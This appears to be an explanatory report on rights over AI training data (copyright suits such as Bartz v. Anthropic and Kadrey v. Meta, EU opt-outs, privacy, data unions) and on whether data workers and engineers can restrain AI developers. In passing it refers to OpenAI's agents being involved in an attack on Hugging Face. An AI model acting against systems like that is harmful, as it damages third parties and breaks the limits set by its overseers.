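Several kinds of claim can apply to the same training data, although critics often talk about "our data" as if a single right covered it. Suppose a photographer posts a wedding picture online and a developer copies it to train an image model. The photographer owns the copyright, and the couple may have a privacy claim because the picture shows them. Some economists also think that all three, along with the millions of other people who contributed to the model, should get a share of what the developer earns from it.

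| Claim | Who holds it | What it can stop | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The creator, or a publisher or employer that has acquired the right | Copying the work, but not using its facts, ideas or style | Before training on paper; usually afterwards in practice, because owners find out late |
| Privacy | The person whom the data describes | In the EU, using personal data without a lawful basis; the US has no general federal equivalent | Before training, through a right to object; afterwards, through requests for erasure |
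| A share in the value | Nobody yet | Nothing by itself, because it is a claim to payment | For as long as the model earns money |

These claims can conflict. The photographer could sell the picture to a developer even if the couple objected. Authors can also lose out to their own publishers. In 2024 the academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its books and journals, and many of the scholars who wrote them learned about the deal from the news.

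### How American judges disagree about fair use

American copyright law allows copying without permission if the use is fair. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. A use counts as "transformative" if it serves a new purpose, which favours the copier. Fair use is a defence, so a developer can copy first and argue that the use was fair if the copyright owner sues.

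The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative (*AI Trends for 2026*, 2026). The judges disagree mainly about harm to the market.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that companies may train on books they bought legally, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated ones (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. The writers who sued feared a flood of competing books, but Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write.

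Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected that comparison because a model, unlike a child who learns to write, is a product that lets one person produce countless competing works. He was worried about "market dilution". A model trained on thousands of romance novels might never repeat a sentence from them, yet it could fill online shops with cheap new ones and cut sales of the originals. Chhabria thought this would often make unlicensed training illegal. But the thirteen authors who sued had barely argued the point and offered no real evidence for it, so Meta won. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to "poor lawyering." As of July 2026, a trial on other issues in the case was still scheduled.

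The dilution argument seems economically sound, and Alsup's comparison to teaching schoolchildren to write is a weak answer to it. It is less clear that copyright is meant to protect authors from competition by works that copy nothing from them. No appeal court has yet decided the question.

The first appeal court to rule on AI training and fair use had a simpler case. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters refused its request for a licence to use Westlaw, a legal database, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor's writers had based many of the questions on Westlaw's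 headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, which Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw did, and hoped to take its customers. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes.

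Rightsholders hope the ruling will extend to generative AI. Madigan (2026) argues that it will in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's system only returned passages from existing opinions. It also competed directly with the database it had copied, and it is hard to argue that Claude competes in the same way with a particular novel.

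*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles and that ChatGPT could repeat some of them almost word for word. Other publishers have joined the litigation, and together they assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Both sides have asked the judge to decide the fair use question without a trial, but the judge had not ruled by early November.

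The Trump administration supports OpenAI and told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reported. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It thinks the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. That distinction seems sensible, because a reader who gets an article's content from a chatbot has little reason to visit the newspaper's website.

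Billions of dollars could depend on the ruling. American law sets a usual minimum of $750 in damages for each infringed work, even if the owner cannot prove any loss. For 10.8 million works, that comes to $8.1 billion, although a court might count fewer works. Other owners are already suing. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 65 American copyright suits against AI companies in its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025), and 128 by July 2026 in its *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026).

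### Did the Anthropic settlement change anything?

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. Damages for deliberate infringement can reach $150,000 per work. The settlement covered 482,460 works, for which the maximum would have been about $72 billion and the usual minimum about $362 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

| | |
|---|---|
| Total payment | $1.5 billion |
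| Works covered | 482,460 |
| Payment per work, before costs and fees | About $3,100 |
| Share of Anthropic's value in September 2025 ($183 billion) | 0.8% |
| Share of Anthropic's value at flotation (about $1.75 trillion) | 0.09% |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes the authors' response as overwhelmingly favourable. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works, and owners had withdrawn only 1,802 works from the settlement. An author who splits the money evenly with a publisher will receive around $1,500, minus costs and lawyers' fees.

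Many authors will receive nothing because the settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. Authors who had not registered their books objected unsuccessfully.

Anthropic can easily afford the $1.5 billion settlement. According to the Associated Press, it raised about $81 billion in its flotation, which is more than fifty times the settlement. It is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. But when it agreed to settle, it was worth about a tenth as much as at its flotation, and it could not rule out a larger jury award.

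The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from the pirate libraries, but not to withdraw or retrain any model. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books in 2024, before the authors sued, so the settlement did not cause that change. Fear of a lawsuit may well have caused it, so copyright law probably did affect the company's conduct.

Other developers now have a strong reason to avoid pirate libraries. If a second-hand book costs $20 to buy and scan, a developer could have legally acquired all 482,460 books for less than $10 million. Under Alsup's ruling, it could then train on them without asking the authors, who earn nothing from a second-hand sale. The settlement therefore made piracy expensive but did not make developers pay for training. Authors can still sue Anthropic over what Claude writes and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

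### Opting out in Europe

European law looks more permissive at first. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis to find patterns. Owners can opt out of commercial mining by reserving their rights, and for online material the reservation must be machine-readable.

A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, has brought the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. It objects to how Google's Gemini chatbot uses the publisher's news articles to answer questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. He takes the provisional view that training involves copying but that the text and data mining exception can cover it (Szpunar, 2026).

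He is stricter about Gemini's answers, which are sometimes based on a web page fetched when a user asks a question. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, such an answer can infringe a publisher's rights if it lets readers skip the article or if Google got past a paywall to read it, but anyone may still repeat facts. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

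Szpunar considered the questions about training to be hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Owners can seldom prove that a developer used a particular work, because the developer keeps the list of works it trained on.

The EU's AI Act is meant to help with this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks large developers to name the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by how much material each supplied. That list will probably include a national newspaper but not the wedding photographer, whose website is tiny. California has required a summary of training data since January 2026, but in even less detail.

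Opt-outs withdraw a good deal of material. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the instructions that websites give to the programs that collect their pages. Within about a year, sites had closed off roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and more than 28% of the text from its most important sources. But an opt-out only works if the developer obeys it, and it doesn't affect copies on other people's websites or models that already exist.

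The British government proposed a similar system in December 2024. Musicians and writers campaigned against it because it would have made them responsible for protecting their own work, and ministers later stopped calling it their preferred option. Britain's present exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model there on copyrighted work normally needs a licence. It can avoid this requirement by training in another country. The picture agency Getty Images had to drop its main claim against Stability AI for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.

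### Does a model contain the works it learned from?

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an illegal copy imported into Britain. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model does not store the pictures. It consists of numbers that the developer adjusted while training it on the pictures.

A week later, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that simple prompts could get ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that memorising is a form of copying not covered by the text and data mining exception.

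GEMA won again in July 2026, against Suno, an American AI music company. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich court compared a model with a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail but still holds the work. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright in training, in the model itself, in offering the model to the public and in the resulting songs. Because the training took place in the United States, the court applied American law to it and decided that it was not fair use. Suno had bypassed YouTube's restrictions to download the songs. The court ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026), and Suno may not produce close imitations of the six songs in the case.

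Both courts may have been right about the systems they considered. A model can memorise a famous lyric that appears on thousands of web pages and retain almost nothing recognisable of a picture that appeared only once in its training data. Whether a model contains a work makes a large legal difference. If it does, the owner can object wherever a company offers the model, even if the company trained it abroad, and can argue that a court should order its deletion. *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of every OpenAI model that incorporates its articles.

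### Consent before training and deletion after it

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act in July 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The Act would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work to train AI without their express prior consent. Developers could not rely on a clause buried in their terms of service, and people could sue without first registering a copyright. Each successful claimant would receive at least $1,000, so awards to 50 million Americans would total at least $50 billion, more than thirty times the Anthropic settlement.

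No developer could ask everyone who has ever written a web page for permission, so a strict consent rule would push developers towards licensed collections and works that are free to use. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of text that was openly licensed or out of copyright and trained two small models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which had a similar training budget and used unlicensed text. But those Llama models were already about two years old, and nobody has shown that the method works for a frontier model. A consent rule could therefore slow AI development considerably, though it would not stop it.

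European privacy law usually doesn't require developers to get people's consent before training on their personal data. A developer needs a lawful basis for using the data, and European regulators accept that its own "legitimate interests" may be enough if they outweigh the interests of the people concerned. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object, although most people never do.

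Europeans can also ask a company to erase their personal data. A developer can easily delete the wedding picture from its collection, but it cannot directly remove what the finished model learned from the picture. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods, which adjust a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, but it is hard to confirm that the information is gone. Retraining the model without the picture would be reliable but too expensive for one request, so developers tend to filter the model's answers instead.

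Regulators can go further and order a company to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. It made the company delete the pictures and the algorithms built with them. In 2022 it obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

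A deletion order removes the profit from unlawful training, whereas a fine may only reduce it. For a frontier developer, deletion would be far worse than paying $3,000 a book. But a judge who can choose between damages and deletion will probably choose damages, and developers know this. Everalbum's pictures were central to its product, while a frontier model learns from billions of documents, only some of them unlawfully obtained, and customers may depend on the model. The threat of deletion would be more credible against a model that had only just gone on sale, which gives owners another reason to want early disclosure.

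### Paying people for their data

The idea of "data as labour" is that people who produce data do useful work for technology companies and should be paid for it. Arrieta-Ibarra, Lanier, Weyl and colleagues set it out in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). They wrote that companies instead treat data as capital, a by-product of online activity that belongs to whoever collects it. Under their proposal, companies should get better data in return for paying, and workers whom AI replaces would have an alternative to a basic income. The paper argued that AI depends on a great many people whose contribution goes unrecorded, and that paying them would create new sources of income and give them some dignity.

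In *Radical Markets* (2018), Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner imagined that a family of four might one day earn more than $20,000 a year from its data, assuming AI became a large part of the economy. A rough calculation gives much smaller sums for now. If AI developers took in $200 billion a year and paid a tenth of it to the world's six billion internet users, each person would receive about $3.30. If they paid out two-thirds, roughly the share of income that workers have traditionally received in rich countries, each would receive about $22. If revenue grew tenfold, to $2 trillion, the same two-thirds share would bring each person about $220 a year, which would matter to a family in rural Kenya but make little difference to one in California.

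An equal split may be the wrong way to divide the money, because a novelist contributes more than someone who posts holiday pictures. But paying people by contribution is also difficult. One person's data makes almost no difference to a large model, so a company bargaining with that person alone will offer almost nothing, however valuable everyone's data is together. For this reason, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggested that people might form data unions and bargain collectively.

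A data union would have less bargaining power than a union of factory workers, who can stop production by striking. If its members withheld their posts, an AI company would still have their older ones and could buy similar posts from people outside the union. Professional writers are in a better position because they produce new work that companies want.

### Viljoen's case for collective control

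Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that payment and individual consent are both based on a misunderstanding of why data matters. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Viljoen argues that companies mostly want data about one person because of what it lets them infer about others. To paraphrase one of the article's examples, a company collects pictures of a man's tattoo and uses them to build a system that identifies gang members. The authorities then detain a different man who has a similar tattoo. The first man may have consented and could even have been paid, but neither would help the detained man, who gave the company no data.

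Acemoglu and colleagues show in *Too Much Data* (2022) that the price of data can fall when one person's data reveals information about others. If a person's friends have already shared information that reveals that person's habits, the person has little privacy left to protect and will sell cheaply. That sale reveals more about the friends, who then have less reason to withhold their own data. Everyone can end up selling for very little, although they would all have preferred that nobody sold.

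Viljoen proposes letting the people affected decide together, through democratic institutions, what data companies may collect and for what purposes. This would not always mean collecting less. A city might reasonably require every household to share data on its water use during a drought, even if some would rather not.

The theory explains well what is wrong with individual consent, but it is hard to apply to a frontier model. Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station, could consult the speakers of one language about one tool. Karen Hao told the AI Now Institute that the project rested on a promise never to undermine the community's sovereignty by giving its data to Big Tech. ChatGPT affects nearly everyone, and people agree on very little. For them, collective control would probably mean ordinary legislation, which is often slow and subject to lobbying.

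### Would licensing protect the richest developers?

Opponents of stronger data rights say that such rights would help the companies they are meant to restrain. OpenAI can afford licences. Its 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A start-up or a university laboratory couldn't pay that, so a duty to license everything might leave the market to a few large companies. Google and Meta would have a further advantage, because their users supply them with enormous amounts of material.

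Ross is an example of the danger. Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on its headnotes but would not license them to a competitor at any price. Ross closed in early 2021 because it could not afford the lawsuit. It lost the appeal more than five years later, when even a win would have come too late to save it.

The objection is weaker for frontier models, because the cost of computing power already keeps nearly everyone out. OpenAI has committed $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud services alone, compared with $50 million a year for News Corp's articles. The objection is much stronger for small, specialised systems like Ross's, the kind Hao would like to see more of.

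Fees could also vary with income. GEMA proposed in 2024 that companies generating music should pay 30% of their net income, so a company with no income would pay little or nothing. Governments could also require owners to license their work to everybody at a set rate, as American law has long done for recordings of published songs. That would have saved Ross, but it would also have taken away Thomson Reuters's right to refuse. A novelist who does not want her books used to train AI at any price would lose the same right. People who mainly want payment should find this acceptable, but those who want consent will not.

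### What developers already have

Developers might stop needing new human material. They have already copied most of the public internet, and the Anthropic settlement did not require any developer to remove what its models had learned from copied work. They can also train a new model on synthetic data, which is text written by an older model. If the older model learned from pirated books, the new one gains some of the books' value without anyone copying them again.

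In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model mainly on the previous one's output. The models lost the rarer parts of the original data and ended up writing nonsense. This seemed reassuring for writers, because it suggested that developers would still need their work. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models do not collapse if developers keep the human data and add synthetic data to it. In mathematics and programming, a model can also practise on problems while a computer checks its answers, which takes much less human writing.

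Rights over old material are therefore giving owners less control over developers, although owners may still be paid for past copying. Rights over new material should remain more effective. A model trained on a collection copied in 2023 does not contain yesterday's election result, so a chatbot that answers questions about the news needs a continuing supply of it. This is why Szpunar's view of fetched articles may matter more to publishers than his view of training.

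### Can a lawfully trained model still be dangerous?

A developer could pay every author and obey every opt-out and still release a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers. Nothing in copyright or privacy law would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Szpunar similarly writes in his opinion that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's implications.

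Supporters of data rights can fairly reply that they never promised to prevent such attacks. They are trying to stop companies from taking people's work and personal information. Some also hope that higher costs would slow the industry down, but the sums paid so far are much too small to do that.

Control over training data could still make models safer if somebody used it for that purpose. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model performed much worse on the subject than one trained on the unfiltered data, with no noticeable loss of general ability, and the missing knowledge was hard to restore through later training. But copyright owners are unlikely to keep such material out of training data, because the publisher of a virology textbook, for example, has a financial incentive to license it to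 developers.

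## Can the people who build AI systems restrain the companies?

A developer that has copied most of the public internet still needs people to turn that material into a product. Some label and rate text for a few dollars an hour, usually as employees of another company. Others are engineers and researchers whom a competitor would readily hire. Either group could in principle refuse to do work it thinks is wrong. The developer would be hurt far more if the engineers and researchers refused than if the labelers did, but many of the engineers and researchers own shares in the company they would be slowing down.

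### What data workers do, and who employs them

To build a content filter, data workers read thousands of passages and mark those that describe things such as torture or child abuse. A model learns from their marks to recognise similar passages. To make a chatbot more useful, workers write sample answers, or compare two answers and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. Workers also label pictures. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP (2025) that labellers had to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and outline them. AI systems learn to write autopsy reports from material like this.

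Developers rarely hire data labellers directly. They contract with an outsourcing firm, which recruits, pays and can dismiss the workers. The outsourcing firm is legally the employer, so it owes them the minimum wage, a safe workplace and severance pay. But the developer usually writes the labelling instructions and decides how much work there will be. Some developers instead use online platforms, where workers may count as self-employed, in which case nobody owes them an employer's duties.

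### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) traced payments along one of these chains, using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four workers. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, the outsourcing firm that employed Mophat Okinyi. About three dozen people labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for the filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 per hour.

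Sama disputed several of the details and said that the $12.50 also had to cover its buildings, managers and other costs.

| | What the workers and documents showed | What Sama replied |
|---|---|---|
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only attend in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

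All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. Four anonymous people can't show how common such injuries were, although Okinyi has since described similar harm under his own name. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without a penalty. If so, OpenAI chose the texts but left Sama to deal with their effects on the workers who read them.

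The arrangement ended in February 2022, eight months early. Sama had begun a separate pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said its East African staff objected when OpenAI's instructions mentioned illegal categories, and that it then cancelled all its work for OpenAI. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted illegal images.

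So people at the bottom of the chain did stop something, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that the work was a way to provide for their families.

### Can a court make the client an employer?

The main Kenyan lawsuits concern Meta, which used Sama to moderate Facebook posts and later to train AI. Sama recruited Daniel Motaung from South Africa in 2019. His lawyers claim that its job advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and didn't mention disturbing content, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Doctors later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. Sama dismissed him soon after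 he tried to form a union, though it says it dismissed him for bullying colleagues.

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. Meta replied that it "was not and has never been his employer." His lawyers argue that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's staff worked inside Facebook's systems and Meta's software measured their screen time.

In January 2023 Meta closed the moderation centre, and more than 180 moderators sued over their dismissal. That June, Judge Byram Ongaya issued interim orders treating Meta as their "true employer" and requiring it to provide psychiatric care. Nothias, a researcher at New York University who has followed the cases, notes that the judge relied partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's software. In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, which supports the moderators, called the ruling probably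 the first of its kind in the world. Its excitement was understandable, because most data workers use their client's software and the same reasoning could apply to most developers.

But the orders were temporary and helped the moderators less than they had hoped. Mediation failed, and in December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt when the moderators went unpaid. Meta also spent more than a year arguing that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, until the Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead in September 2024. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the court ordered a Meta director to come and answer questions about her written evidence, and that the moderators were still waiting for a hearing date. Four years after Motaung sued, no court had decided whether anyone had mistreated him. American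 moderators, who also worked for contractors, did better. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay them $52 million.

A newer case is about AI training itself. Thirty former Sama workers sued in 2026, alleging that they had to label sexual and violent footage, some of it recorded by Meta's smart glasses. They want the court to cancel their confidentiality agreements and award them 100 million shillings each, or roughly $770,000, according to Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. An exit form filed with the court bars departing workers from discussing the job for five years. Meta and Sama have denied the similar claims in the older moderators' case.

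Kenya's parliament may decide who the employer is before the courts do. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill would make outsourcing firms liable for their workers' claims and stop them from arguing in their defence that someone else benefited from the work, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. Workers' groups object that the bill would shield the firms' foreign clients from those claims. A worker would have an easier case against Sama and perhaps none against Meta, which has much more money. By July 2026 the bill had passed the Senate and was at its second reading in the National Assembly, according to Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (2026). The High Court had just dismissed a challenge to it as premature.

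The bill's sponsor told critics that it would make Kenya more attractive to investors, Kenyans.co.ke reported. Kenyan politicians have some reason to worry about losing business, because clients may leave a country that makes them liable for one that does not. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 because Meta had ended its contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

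### Organising workers who are easy to replace

More than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union in Nairobi in May 2023, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Kenyan data labellers also wanted a union but found it difficult to set one up, so they founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025. It gained 339 members in its first week, Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reported, and had 1,100 by June 2026. An association can advise its members and embarrass companies, but it lacks a recognised union's right to negotiate pay. Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, says in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that most members hide their membership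 because they fear reprisals from the platforms.

Evidence about working conditions mostly comes from small surveys by groups that want to improve them. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), produced with the association's help, surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers who volunteered to take part while Meta was pulling out. Men earned about 26,100 shillings (roughly $200) in the previous month from their main platform or firm, and women about 21,800. Adjusted for hours, most workers' pay met the legal minimum for comparable jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover living costs plus the internet access, power and insurance that self-employed people pay for themselves. Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month, and six in ten respondents found the job mentally exhausting.

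Those percentages can't be generalized to Kenya as a whole, but they suggest that a minimum wage is the wrong test for people who supply their own workplace. Low pay also occurs in rich countries. The Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 hours.

Joan Kinyua, the association's president, told the AI Now Institute that "naming and shaming" has worked where the law has not, because AI companies dislike bad publicity for their products. Some evidence supports her. Sama's managers told four workers that it had stopped working for OpenAI because of an earlier exposé of its work for Facebook. But workers can also lose their jobs because of publicity. In the 2026 lawsuit, one of the thirty says that Sama declared their positions redundant after details of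 the smart-glasses project leaked.

### Would better pay slow a developer down?

Reformers have proposed several ways to improve these jobs. Joint-employer liability would give both the developer and the outsourcing firm an employer's duties, so a developer could no longer avoid those duties by using a contractor. Due diligence laws would require large companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and correct them. Minimum standards could limit exposure to disturbing material and require pay for time spent waiting and training. In late 2025, the Data Labelers Association planned a code of this kind for the labelling platforms. In November 2026, the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation and for tighter rules across the whole outsourcing industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*).

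Joint-employer status has proved easy to escape in the United States. Federal labour officials decided in 2023 that Google jointly employed a group of YouTube Music contractors in Texas, who then voted 41–0 to join a union. Google refused to bargain, and within a year its contract with their outsourcing firm ended and they lost their jobs. The European Union has weakened the due diligence directive it adopted in 2024, restricting it to the very largest companies, postponing it to 2029 and dropping the common rule on victims' right to sue.

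Even if the reformers had got everything they wanted, it would hardly have affected OpenAI. OpenAI valued its work with Sama at about $150,000, which buys 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Paying every worker an extra $10 an hour would have transformed their lives and cost another $120,000, at a time when OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

This is awkward for Karen Hao's argument that AI companies, like empires, grow rich by exploiting labour. Developers now spend far more on human data than they did in 2021, so a general pay rise would cost them more, but chips and data centres still dwarf the bill. The low pay seems worse for being so unnecessary. It also means that fair pay wouldn't do much to restrain the companies. (Hao has corrected her book's figure for Google's planned data centre in Chile, as she told The Intercept. The centre could have used more water than the local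 population, not a thousand times as much.)

A right to information might restrain the companies more. Kinyua wants to know who she is working for and what she is helping to build. Labellers who knew that could refuse a project or warn the public about it, as engineers sometimes do. But many don't know the client's name, and their contracts often forbid them to say anything.

Developers also need less of this labour for each model than they once did. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, replacing many human ratings of harmfulness. Computers also check much of the models' practice in programming and mathematics. These methods mean people have to read less disturbing text, but they also weaken the threat of a strike.

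The remaining work increasingly goes to specialists. Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 general data annotators in September 2025 and said it would hire many more specialists. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade difficult tasks, said that year that it paid more than $85 an hour on average. These professionals are harder to replace than Sama's labellers were, but most of them do the work on the side, for a few weeks at a time, and have little reason to organise.

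### The "right to warn"

Engineers and researchers inside the companies often know what is being built, but until recently they risked a great deal by talking about it.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take anyone's shares. That July Anthropic gave up similar clauses it had put in some severance agreements.

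Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them did not give their names. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about were perfectly legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

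- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who release confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the most contentious. A company can reasonably fear that a mistaken employee will publish something that helps a competitor or a hacker. But employees gain little from a right to complain only to the people they are complaining about. To address the company's fear, the letter made publication a last resort and said that staff should use an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

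### What the whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53 put part of the letter into law. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for taking their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and, at least every three months, tell their directors what comes through it.

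The second ground will probably matter more, because few employees could show that their company was about to injure more than fifty people. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who sees the company skip a promised test can report a breach of the law without proving that a disaster is coming. If the report contributes to the employee's dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

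SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that are legal. Earlier versions of the bill covered contractors, but the final one does not, so it would not protect Sama's labellers even if they worked in San Francisco. It also does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

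The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids the conduct behind it. They could complain to the Department of Labor, and later sue in federal court, to get their job back and receive double their lost pay. A company couldn't use an employment contract to make them waive these rights.

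This bill deserves more attention than it gets. It would cost taxpayers almost nothing and requires no agreement about how to make AI safe. It would also strengthen other checks on the companies, since attorneys general, courts and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee all depend on somebody telling them what is happening inside the lab. But a whistleblower law works only when an employee recognises the danger, and the OpenAI employees who noticed suspicious activity before the Hugging Face attack did not recognise it.

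### When staff protests have worked

Employees have also tried to change decisions directly, mostly about military customers.

| Staff action | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon (2018) | Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons |
| Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government (2024) | Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract |
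| Kokotajlo and others resisted OpenAI's exit agreements (2024) | OpenAI dropped them |
| About 200 Google DeepMind employees asked the company to end its military contracts (2024) | Google kept them, and in February 2025 it withdrew its 2018 promise about weapons |
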